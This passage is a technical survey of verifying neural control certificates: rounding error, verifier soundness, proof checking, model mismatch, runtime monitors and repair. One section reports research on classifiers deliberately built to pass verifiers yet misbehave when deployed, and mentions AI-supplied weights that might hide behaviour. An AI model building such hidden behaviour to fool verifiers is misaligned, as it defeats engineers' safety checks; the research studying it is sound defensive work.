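(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The exact answer is 1. In single precision the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million. Numbers of ordinary size still produce a tiny discrepancy. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which addition comes first.

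Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, and programmers rarely fix the order. A graphics processor computes partial sums in parallel and then combines them. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can vary from run to run. Because rounding errors depend on the order, a network with the same weights may compute slightly different functions in use, even though the weights define a single function mathematically.

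### Verifiers that approved misbehaving networks

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two senses in which a verifier can be sound. A theoretically sound verifier gives bounds that contain the network's exact output. A practically sound one gives bounds that contain every output the deployed code can produce. Sums of three numbers are enough to show that neither property implies the other. If a verifier evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 with guaranteed bounds, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 1. These bounds contain the exact answer, but not the 0 returned by code that adds 1 to 2⁵³ before subtracting 2⁵³.

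Szász and colleagues tested whether this matters for real tools by building image classifiers that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. With the same weights, one network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in some environments and 0.1% in others. They ran eight verifiers, one in three configurations, on 100 images. Every verifier caught the easiest of the four attacks but missed at least two of the others. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the α,β-CROWN tool, which researchers have used to check many neural Lyapunov functions.

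These networks were classifiers, not certificates, and their makers designed them to deceive. Honest training is very unlikely to produce one. The result still weakens one of the main arguments for certificates, that nobody has to trust the learner if the verifier is sound. That argument holds for the exact mathematical function, but if the weights come from a supplier or an AI system that might try to hide something, engineers also need guarantees about the arithmetic of the deployed code.

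### Rounding error and the margin

Honestly trained networks can also violate a guarantee that assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for all inputs within some distance of a given input. Murray searched for violations and found them in all three networks tested. In single precision the distances were far too small to matter, but in 16-bit formats some were large enough to be meaningful. Murray looked for inputs at the very edge of the guarantee, where the margin is almost zero. A certificate for an honestly trained network is therefore in danger only where its margin is smaller than the rounding error, which engineers can estimate.

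In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The model assumes that no number becomes too large to represent, which must be checked separately, and it needs a small extra term for numbers very close to zero. In a sum of n products, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order of the additions, so the error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values.

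For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, this bound allows an error of about 4, because there are two additions, u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision, and the absolute values sum to just over 2⁵⁴. With a bound that large, a computed answer of 0 or 1 can't be relied on.

For a network of ReLU units, Murray bounds the error Dₖ after layer k in terms of the error after the previous layer. Leaving out the biases and some much smaller terms, the bound is

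Dₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ Dₖ₋₁ + (n + 1)u ‖|Wₖ|‖ rₖ₋₁.

Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, ‖|Wₖ|‖ is the same factor with each weight replaced by its absolute value, n is the number of inputs to each unit, and rₖ₋₁ is the largest possible size of the layer's input. The first term is the error already in the layer's input, which the layer may amplify, and the second is the error the layer adds.

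Suppose a controller has two hidden layers of 64 units, the state is at distance 1 from the target, and the two stretching factors are 2 and 6 in every layer. With n = 64 throughout, (n + 1)u is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, and the errors build up as follows.

| Layer | Largest input | Amplified old error | New error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 1 | 0 | 0.000023 | 0.000023 |
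| Second hidden | 2 | 0.000046 | 0.000046 | 0.000093 |
| Output | 4 | 0.000186 | 0.000093 | 0.00028 |

The motor command is therefore within 0.0003 of its exact value. We can check whether a proof still holds with this error by using the earlier barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², for which dB/dt is at least 0.3 on the unit circle. The gradient of B has length 2 there and the control inputs add directly to the rates of change, so an input error of 0.00028 changes dB/dt by at most 0.00056. If a network of this kind replaced the original controller and a verifier proved the same margin of 0.3, that margin would be more than 500 times the largest change in dB/dt that rounding could cause.

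In 16-bit arithmetic (float16), u is 8,192 times larger. The error bound then rises above 2, which is too large to prove anything, even if the real error is small. Engineers must also use the u for the precision at which the hardware multiplies and adds, which can differ from the precision in which the program stores its numbers.

Rounding in the certificate itself usually doesn't affect the machine, because the barrier B is used only in the proof and the machine responds only to the controller's output. Control barrier functions and runtime monitors are exceptions. The software evaluates these functions during operation, so the same kind of estimate has to cover the function and its slope.

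For a Lyapunov function, the margin shrinks to zero at the target, so rounding error exceeds it close to the target. In the earlier example, an input error e of at most 0.0003 turns the system into dx/dt = −x + x³ + e. V = x² still decreases wherever |x|(1 − x²) is greater than 0.0003, which is true from about |x| = 0.0003 to |x| = 0.9998. The proof now shows only that the state ends up within about 0.0003 of the target, not that it converges, though few machines have sensors that could detect the difference.

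Two results suggest that ordinary networks behave as these estimates predict. When Murray added the single-precision error terms to the certifier's test, the share of images with a guarantee fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for a network that reads handwritten digits. It fell from 46% to 19% for a network with 3,072 inputs that classifies colour photographs, and in float16 no image kept its guarantee. Networks for control have far fewer inputs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) took 208 properties that verifiers had refuted for exact arithmetic and translated the networks into C. Most of the properties were for networks that control or model vehicles and similar systems. In 206 cases, at least one of the original counterexamples also violated the property in the compiled program.

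Murray's bound covers ReLU units, which involve a comparison but no rounding. Tanh units add an error that depends on the mathematical library. Manino and colleagues show that such functions can also lose basic properties in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the softsign function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A margin of 0.3 easily absorbs this drop, but a proof that relies on the function never decreasing would not hold for the deployed code.

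### Verifying or simplifying the deployed arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs. Software verifiers for C can already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions like tanh made no visible difference. Successive versions of these tools have improved, but their verdict on a whole neural controller is not yet useful evidence.

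Making the deployed arithmetic predictable is easier. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds contain the deployed output if they are computed in the same order as the deployed code, with the same precision and rounding rules. Engineers may not be able to fix the order of operations on a graphics processor. But a controller with six inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs needs only about 4,600 multiplications, which a small processor can carry out one after another in a fixed order. The verifier then has to follow that order exactly, and a new compiler or chip may change it.

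Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a small step, such as 1/1,024. Adding these numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum becomes too large for the processor's number format. If the processor keeps the products exact while it adds them and rounds once at the end, each unit's rounding error is at most half a step, however many inputs the unit has. Fixed-point numbers cover a limited range, so engineers must also prove that no sum can overflow.

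### Proofs that a small program can check

The standard remedy for errors in the solver is to have it produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou, a verifier for networks of ReLU and similar units, can do this. It splits the problem into cases by fixing which units are on or off, until the constraints in each case are linear and contradict each other. Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints exposes such a contradiction.

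The function from the section on scaling makes a good example: F(x) = 0.3 + p − q, with p = max(0, x), q = max(0, 2x − 1) and x between −1 and 1. To prove that F is always positive, assume that F ≤ 0, which means p − q ≤ −0.3. If the second unit is off, then q = 0 and the constraints include

p ≤ −0.3 and −p ≤ 0.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is impossible. If the second unit is on, then q = 2x − 1 and the constraints include

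p − q ≤ −0.3, q − 2x ≤ −1, x − p ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1.

These also add up to 0 ≤ −0.3. Every multiplier is 1 here, but in general the multipliers are different fractions. The solver had to find which unit to split on and which constraints to combine, while the checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover all possibilities and that the sums are right.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how to do the check with exact fractions. The check accepts a list of multipliers if none is negative, the weighted left-hand sides cancel out and the weighted right-hand sides add up to less than zero. The solver can use floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, because a rounding error at that stage can cause the check to reject a proof but cannot make it accept a false one. For a problem with d variables, d + 1 non-zero multipliers are always enough.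 *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time for such a check grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

The difficulty is the number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) tested Marabou on 12 neural certificates for control systems, each with 65 to 198 ReLU units. The average proof contained about 164,000 lists of multipliers. Many of these belong to lemmas, which are tighter limits on a variable that the solver derived but often never used. The researchers trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest.

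They also delete lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. In the example, the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −0.3. If the original limit had been x ≤ 1.2 and a lemma had lowered it to 1, the constraints would still add up to a contradiction, 0 ≤ −0.1, without the lemma. For the neural certificates, these two steps reduced the average proof to about 51,000 lists and the checking time from 14 seconds to less than 3. Across six sets of problems, proofs became 37% to 82% smaller, and the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

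Five of the 12 certificate problems ended with a proof, six had a genuine counterexample, and one ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues used Marabou's built-in checker for these measurements. A team that included Isac has also written a formally verified checker in the proof assistant Imandra, but left extending it to the lemmas for future work. The proofs apply to the exact mathematical network, so they don't rule out rounding errors in the deployed code.

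Marabou's proofs also do not yet cover bound propagation, the method used for the largest verified certificates. Proof size would be a problem too. Shi and colleagues examined 2.7 billion regions in their final check of an eight-variable quadrotor, so a proof with 100 bytes per region would take up 270 gigabytes. It may be more practical to prove once that the verifier's code is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier.

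### Checkers that AI agents wrote and proved correct

Building a formally verified checker used to take specialists months or years. In Philipp's study, published in November 2026, AI agents did all of that work, most of them running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of proof and definitions for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and 87,000 lines of Rust. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

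The agents extended z3 so that it writes a certificate with every "unsat" answer. Each step of the certificate names the earlier steps it follows from, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. For most queries, two separate checkers then read the certificate. One comes directly from an Isabelle theory that includes a proof of the checker's soundness. The other is a faster Rust program that the agents verified with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust code by sending queries to z3. To avoid relying on z3 in this step, the checkers also certified the answers z3 gave during that verification.

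The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus took to verify the packages. This success rate is weak evidence about other software, because the packages were the three Rust checkers and 17 of the project's own examples, and Philipp notes that the certificate format was built to cover them.

The project compared the checkers' verdicts with those of existing tools and found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three proof checkers. One of these checkers, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8 because it treats a leading zero as marking a base-8 number, as some programming languages do. It therefore accepts an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula is contradictory. A small checker is easier to get right than a solver, but it can still have bugs. Within days, z3's maintainers had fixed two of the three defects reported to them and closed the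 third report.

The solver Sundance ignores commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it can return "unsat" because of an assumption that no longer applies. Its proof is then valid, but for a different problem, and a checker given only the proof will accept it. Philipp's z3 checkers therefore also read the original query and confirm that each assumption in the proof still applies.

The verification still relied on trusting Isabelle's core and code generator, several compilers, the first stages of Verus, the programs that read the input files and print the verdicts, and the specifications. Verus had three known bugs that let it accept false statements about ordinary code. None affected the certified answers, because every certificate also had to pass a checker that doesn't run Verus.

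The agents' own tests did not reliably detect errors. The definition of one of Verus's internal languages failed four of six independent reviews, although all the tests had passed each time. In one round, a reviewer constructed a false query that the system reported as certified. When Philipp planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary scripts meant to stop agents from tampering with specifications and tests had six gaps. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so agents reviewing each other's work may have missed the same kinds of errors.

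The study did not test any neural certificates. Its methods should partly carry over to them, since z3 is one of the solvers that Fossil uses and the study's proof certificates include Farkas multipliers for linear arithmetic. But the programs that read the queries accept only queries of the kind Verus produces, and the checkers have no rules for tanh or sine. Someone would still have to build the equivalent for dReal or α,β-CROWN.

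### What cheaper proofs change

Murray's work is another example of how much effort verification can take. Over several weeks, Claude Code wrote about 9,000 lines of proof for the theory of rounding errors in the proof assistant Rocq, under the supervision of a single researcher. Murray read the main definitions and theorem statements closely, and they needed many rounds of corrections before they matched the mathematics on paper. The proofs did not need close reading, because Rocq checks them. If this is typical, people who produce verified certificates will increasingly spend their effort deciding whether they have stated the right theorem.

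Proof assistants can also join a solver's result about a network to a proof about the whole machine. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a language called Vehicle for this. Their main example is a car on a straight road in a shifting crosswind. A neural network π steers it, using the latest sensor reading y of the car's position and the previous reading z. The engineer first proves in a proof assistant that the car never leaves the road under any controller for which

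|π(y, z) + 2y − z| < 1.25 whenever |y| and |z| are at most 3.25.

A neural network solver then has to check only this inequality, which does not involve the wind or the road. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four proof assistants. They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device that changes continuously over time.

This division makes it simple to allow for rounding. If the solver proves the inequality with 1.24 in place of 1.25, and the rounding error is below 0.01, the deployed code satisfies the original inequality. The proof about the car covers every controller that satisfies the original inequality, including the one that the rounded arithmetic computes, so nobody has to redo that proof.

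The solver still reads the network from an ONNX file, a format without a formal definition. If the network were defined inside the proof assistant, a proof about it would not depend on how another program reads that file. Cao and colleagues, who use Lean to check formulas, cite the TorchLean project, which formalises neural networks in Lean. Engineers would still need evidence that the machine code on the controller computes the function defined in Lean.

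## When the real system differs from the model

A certificate can pass every check described so far and still prove little about the real system. The wet road in the two-car example was one mismatch between the model and the real system. There are many others, such as worn tyres, shifted payloads and delayed sensor readings. The proof's conclusion applies to the real system only if the certificate holds by a margin larger than the mismatch.

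### How much model error a certificate tolerates

Let the plant follow dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) + d, where d collects everything the model leaves out and may change from moment to moment. Suppose the size of d never exceeds e. If V falls at a rate of at least m in the model, and its gradient is never longer than G, then on the plant

dV/dt = ∇V · f + ∇V · d ≤ −m + Ge.

V therefore still decreases as long as m > Ge.

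In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the slowest decrease in V over the states with 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 is 0.077, at |x| = 0.2. The steepest slope of V is 1.8, at |x| = 0.9. The proof therefore tolerates an error of 0.077/1.8, or about 0.043. This is pessimistic because the two extremes occur at different states. Comparing the decrease with the slope at each state gives |x|(1 − x²) > e, the inequality that covered rounding errors in the previous section. This raises the tolerated error to 0.17.

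Rounding errors were around 0.0003. Model errors can be hundreds of times larger, and then they take away a visible part of the certified region:

| Largest model error e | Certified starting states | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x\| below 1 | at the target |
| 0.1 | \|x\| below about 0.95 | within about 0.10 |
| 0.2 | \|x\| below about 0.88 | within about 0.21 |
| 0.3 | \|x\| below about 0.79 | within about 0.34 |
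| 0.4 | none | no guarantee |

The table's figures are not conservative, since a constant push of 0.3 does make the state settle at 0.34, and sends it to infinity from any start above 0.79. A constant push of 0.4 sends it to infinity even if it starts at the target. An engineer who slightly underestimates e may therefore lose little or everything, depending on how close e is to 0.385, the largest value of |x|(1 − x²).

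Model errors that vanish at the target weaken the guarantee less. If the coefficient a in dx/dt = −x + ax³ is unknown but lies between 0.8 and 1.5, V = x² still proves convergence to the target itself from every |x| below 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that the target is a resting point under every allowed disturbance. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) proves that V shrinks by a fixed factor at every step whatever the disturbances do, which is possible only under the same assumption. That assumption is reasonable for an uncertain friction coefficient but not for wind, which pushes a drone even when it is at its hover point.

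### Late and inaccurate measurements

In the example of the cart driving towards a wall at x = 1, a measurement delay can cause a collision. The barrier h = 1 − x allows any speed up to γ(1 − x). Suppose γ is 2 per second and the cart always drives at this limit, but its controller uses the position measured 0.3 seconds earlier. A cart that starts from rest one metre away hits the wall after 0.58 seconds, at about 0.9 m/s. In the model, which has no delay, it never reaches the wall. Under this rule, the cart avoids the wall only if the delay is at most 1/(2.718γ), or about 0.18 seconds.

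A constant sensor error is easier to handle. If the sensor can be wrong by a centimetre, the cart can end up at most a centimetre beyond the modelled wall, so engineers can place the modelled wall a centimetre closer.

An error in the speed itself requires a tighter condition. If the cart may move up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, dh/dt can be as low as −γh − 0.1, and the cart can end up 0.1/γ, or 5 cm, beyond the wall. Lowering the speed limit to γ(1 − x) − 0.1 restores the guarantee, but the controller must then command a stop 5 cm before the wall. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which applies barrier conditions to a language model's output, proves more generally that the guarantee holds if the largest effect of the disturbance is added to the required rate of change. The proof covers only disturbances that act through the control input, which for a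 cart with momentum include weak brakes but not a moving wall.

### Certificates that hold for a set of dynamics

One can train a certificate to tolerate more error instead of checking afterwards how much it tolerates. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) does this in discrete time for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set. The certificate V is at most 1 on the starting states, above 1 on the unsafe states, and falls by at least m at every step until the system reaches the goal. In the robust version, V must fall for every next state within a distance e of the predicted one. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, an error of e can raise V by at most Le, so if V falls by m in the model, it still falls by at least m − Le on the plant. The certificate therefore tolerates any e below m/L.

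A flatter V tolerates more error, so one training method penalises the network when an upper bound on L exceeds a cap. Another trains against the worst next state that a search can find. The verifier Marabou then searches for the largest e at which the robust conditions provably hold. The test systems were an inverted pendulum and a spacecraft docking with another in two dimensions.

| Largest error proved safe | Standard training | Capped slope | Worst-case search |
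|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, first results | 0.0015 | 0.0084 | 0.0078 |
| Pendulum, mean of five reruns | 0.0042 | 0.0072 | 0.0081 |
| Docking, first results | 0.0094 | 0.0172 | 0.0131 |
| Docking, mean of five reruns | 0.0086 | 0.0163 | 0.0124 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 4.6 times comes from the first row, where standard training happened to do badly. Over five reruns, capping the slope improved the pendulum's bound by a factor of 1.7 and the docking bound by 1.9. Checking the bound directly with Marabou also gave a larger value than the formula m/L. For the pendulum, m is 0.005 and the capped L is about 4.2 in the paper's norm, so the formula guarantees only 0.0012, a seventh of what Marabou proved.

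These bounds are small in physical terms. At full torque, the pendulum's motor changes the angular velocity by 8 rad/s in one step, and an error of 0.0084 is about 0.1% of that. If the motor were 1% weaker than modelled, the error would exceed the bound whenever the controller commanded more than about a tenth of full torque.

Wang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 starts per model with disturbances at every step. When an adversary chose disturbances of up to 0.01, the pendulum with standard training reached its goal safely in 39% of runs. With random disturbances five times as large, it succeeded in 100%. Random disturbances largely cancel out over time, whereas a steady crosswind or a miscalibrated motor pushes the same way at every step. A high success rate under random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to model error.

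Robustness also makes training harder. When the cap for the docking task was lowered from 1 to 0.8, training did not finish within 12 hours. Every method used the same starting region, so the experiments don't show how much robustness reduces the certified area, whereas the table for the one-variable example does. The experiments also cover only errors in the next state; errors in the controller's observations are left to future work.

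A simpler kind of certificate can extend robustness to larger systems. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a neural controller together with a polytope, a region with flat faces that trajectories cannot leave. Their condition can be verified by checking signs, and the method scaled to systems with more than 50 state variables. It scales well partly because the certificate is not itself a neural network.

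### Where the error bound comes from

Every robust certificate guarantees safety on the condition that the model error never exceeds a bound e. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the error stays within that bound.

Suppose engineers compare the pendulum's real and predicted next states in 3,000 independent trials, and the largest difference is 0.0084. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of steps exceed this value. At 20 steps per second, 0.1% is an average of one step every 50 seconds. One small excess rarely matters, because V has usually fallen far enough to offset it, but the worst-case theorem no longer applies as stated. The trials also support the 0.1% figure only for the floor, temperature and payload used.

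*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* treats model mismatch as a disturbance once a rigorous bound on the mismatch is available, for example from Gaussian-process regression. The regression fits a function to the measured errors and gives a band around it. The band is a guarantee only if the true error is as smooth as the regression assumes, and the data cannot fully confirm that.

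Physical limits give firmer bounds. A motor cannot exceed its rated torque. An operator can also ground a drone when the forecast wind is above 10 m/s, which makes the bound an operating restriction that a safety case can state in its context and an inspector can enforce.

A bound may also stop holding when the controller changes. For example, a rigid model of a flexible robot arm leaves out the arm's vibrations. These may stay tiny under a gentle controller, so engineers measure a small e. A retrained controller that switches direction near the arm's natural frequency can amplify the vibrations until the model is badly wrong. After retraining, engineers must therefore measure e again as well as repeat the verification.

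Choosing a very large e in response to these doubts may make the certified region vanish, as it did at 0.4 in the one-variable example. A worst-case bound has to include the strongest gust that could occur, however rare, which is the main reason to treat some disturbances as random.

### Certificates for random systems

A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of failure instead of excluding failure. Let the next state x⁺ depend on the current state and on random noise. The conditions are

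B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,

B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) at every safe state,

where E is the average over the noise. They imply that

P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state. To prove this, freeze the system at the moment it first becomes unsafe. After any number of steps, the average of B over all possible runs is still at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 in every run that has failed and at least 0 in every other run, so this average is at least the probability of having failed. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, so it holds for all time.

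The Lyapunov version has the same form. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that, with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c, the state stays where V is below c and converges to the target. If V(x₀) is a twentieth of c, that probability is at least 95%. The paper uses a neural function farther from the target and a quadratic one close to it, where a neural function may violate the Lyapunov condition.

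Cao and colleagues, in their work on monitoring learned barriers, give an example that one can check by hand:

x⁺ = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²), with ξ random and uniform between −1 and 1.

The system is safe while |x| < 1, and B = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so E[B(x⁺)] = x²(1 − x²)², which is at most x² in the safe set. From x₀ = 0.4, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is therefore at most 0.4² = 0.16.

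The true probability is zero, because the random factor is at most 2 in size and |x(1 − x²)| is at most 0.385, so the state never gets beyond 0.77. This worst-case argument proves more than the probabilistic one. If the noise were unbounded, such as Gaussian noise, a worst-case argument would prove nothing, but the supermartingale bound might still be useful.

A supermartingale certificate depends on the distribution of the noise, and small errors in the assumed distribution can invalidate it. If the factor 1.5 is really 1.6, the average of the squared factor rises from 1 to 1.10, and B increases on average wherever |x| is below about 0.22. The certificate is then invalid, although the state still never gets beyond 0.81. A certificate condition can therefore fail while the system remains safe, so an alarm based on that condition can be triggered falsely.

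### Verifying a short distance ahead

Checks during operation can concentrate on where the system is now, while checks before deployment have to anticipate every state and every error. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, run a verifier on board. At every control step, their monitor computes a region that contains all states the system could reach within a short time, and the verifier checks the certificate's conditions only in that region. If a condition fails there, the monitor issues a warning and can activate a fail-safe controller.

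The monitor must predict far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time. If observations arrive every T seconds and each check takes less than T, the result of one check must remain valid until the next result arrives, up to 2T after the first check began. The region must therefore cover 2T plus the time the fail-safe needs. If T is 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe takes 5 seconds, the region must cover 5.2 seconds.

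The monitor requires only the limits on the controller's outputs, not the controller itself. For ReLU barriers, it also saves work by running checks only when the predicted region touches the unsafe set. It then goes through the barrier's boundary piece by piece, much as Ren and colleagues' method does, but only within the predicted region.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. After two hours, an ordinary verifier had not finished checking one of their barriers, a network with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, even when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. For the barrier that the verifier had not finished checking, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it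 predicted 20 seconds ahead. Predicting further ahead finds more faults in the certificate, but it also interrupts more flights that might have ended safely, because the predicted region contains many states that the satellite never visits.

The average time is encouraging, but the soundness theorem holds only if every check finishes in time, including those near the barrier's boundary, where there are the most pieces. The theorem also assumes that the predicted region contains the satellite's path. The monitor computes that region from a linearised model, so it can detect a faulty certificate but may not detect a faulty model. Engineers could add a simple test of the model by checking whether the satellite is inside the region predicted one step earlier. If it is not, the model or its error bound is wrong.

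### Testing the certificate against observed behaviour

The statistical monitor by Cao and colleagues, from October 2026, uses only the changes in B along the real trajectory, without a model. It sets λ, the weight that determines how much the next change affects its score, from recent changes in B. The weight is zero while B has been falling and larger when B has been rising steadily, but never more than 1/B, so that the score cannot become negative.

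In the one-variable system above, the monitor rarely raised an alarm while the certificate was valid. Across 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, even the worst starting state produced alarms in only 0.9% of runs. In a two-variable oscillator, an unmodelled push added after step 100 invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, yet the oscillator never left its safe set. In another system, whose learned barrier was wrong from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

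The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm, controlled by a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Each of the three tasks had its own barrier, which was trained on 20 normal runs and not verified. The test measured how often the arm left its workspace under faults such as rotated commands or a constant force pushing on its hand. When an alarm went off, the arm's brakes locked its joints.

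| Fault (30 runs each) | Left the workspace, no monitor | Runs with an alarm | Left the workspace, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 25 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 20 | 24 | 7 |
| All faults | 83 | 137 | 19 |

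The stop prevented about three quarters of the exits. Most of the exits it missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds after the start, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The weaker push never took the arm out of its workspace, but it set off the alarm in half the runs, and two runs that would otherwise have completed their task did not.

These results also depend on a deliberately sensitive setting, which lowers the alarm threshold early in a run but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The stop left 11% of faulty runs unsafe with this setting, 22% with the constant threshold that keeps the 10% guarantee, and 36% with a threshold that is slower to raise an alarm.

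### Repairing the controller or the certificate

A stopped robot is safe but can't finish its task, so someone has to correct the controller or the certificate. Cao and colleagues used a few extra runs to estimate how the faulty arm moved in response to its commands, then used that estimate to adjust the commands. Of the 180 runs with a faulty arm, only 1 then left the workspace, and 101 completed their task, up from 12. The adjusted controller has no proof, so these results are evidence from testing.

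Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) do produce a new proof in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, but for a different kind of change. The dynamics stay the same, but a new stationary obstacle appears, such as fallen rocks in a mine where a vehicle drives the same route every day. The old certificate does not treat the obstacle as unsafe.

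The method keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, it reuses the hidden layers of an earlier certificate and recomputes only the last layer. The certificate is then B(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the fixed output of the hidden layers and w is the vector of unknown weights. Each barrier condition is linear in w, so a linear program can find suitable weights quickly. The program imposes the conditions at grid points, with margins from Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. If no weights work, the method also adjusts the controller in the box, and if that fails, it retrains both there. A final step bounds the two certificates at the states where trajectories enter and leave the box, to prove that switching between them never lets B rise above zero, the limit of the safe side.

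Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small benchmark systems, adding five obstacles to each, and it succeeded every time. Retraining from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the systems, where it took between 19 and 25 minutes. Local repair took 68, 50 and 322 seconds in those cases. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times is the mean of these three comparisons, which range from 3.5 to 26. For the first obstacle on the fourth system, a pendulum, repair took 932 seconds. Repairs for later obstacles were mostly much faster, with averages between 11 and 85 seconds, because the method could start from a repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controllers.

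Choosing the size of the box takes trial and error. In a mountain-car benchmark, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, a box at 60% of the default size was too small for any repair to succeed. At 140%, the fast methods failed and local retraining took 403 seconds.

When an obstacle stays in place, repair has an advantage over shielding, in which software checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In one benchmark with three new obstacles, a shield intervened 1,354 times over 200 runs and used 573 seconds of computation, and 97% of the runs succeeded. Repair took 96 seconds in total, and all runs succeeded.

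The new proof assumes that the dynamics still match the model and that the perception system has reported the obstacle's position correctly. If the tyres have worn smooth, a new certificate based on the old dynamics is no better than the old one. During the repair, whether it takes 11 seconds or 15 minutes, the vehicle has no valid certificate near the obstacle. A mining vehicle can wait at a distance, but an aircraft can't, so it needs another controller to keep it safe in the meantime.

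### Whether an alarm comes in time

Supporters of monitoring regard it as a remedy for the weakest assumption in a certificate. A monitor can detect conditions, such as a wet floor, that were absent when the proof was made in the laboratory, and the robot arm example shows that acting on the alarm can prevent most failures. Henzinger and colleagues present their monitor as a complement to verification before deployment, and acknowledge that a fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving its safe set. Cao and colleagues caution that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system will become unsafe, and that a system may become unsafe without triggering an alarm.

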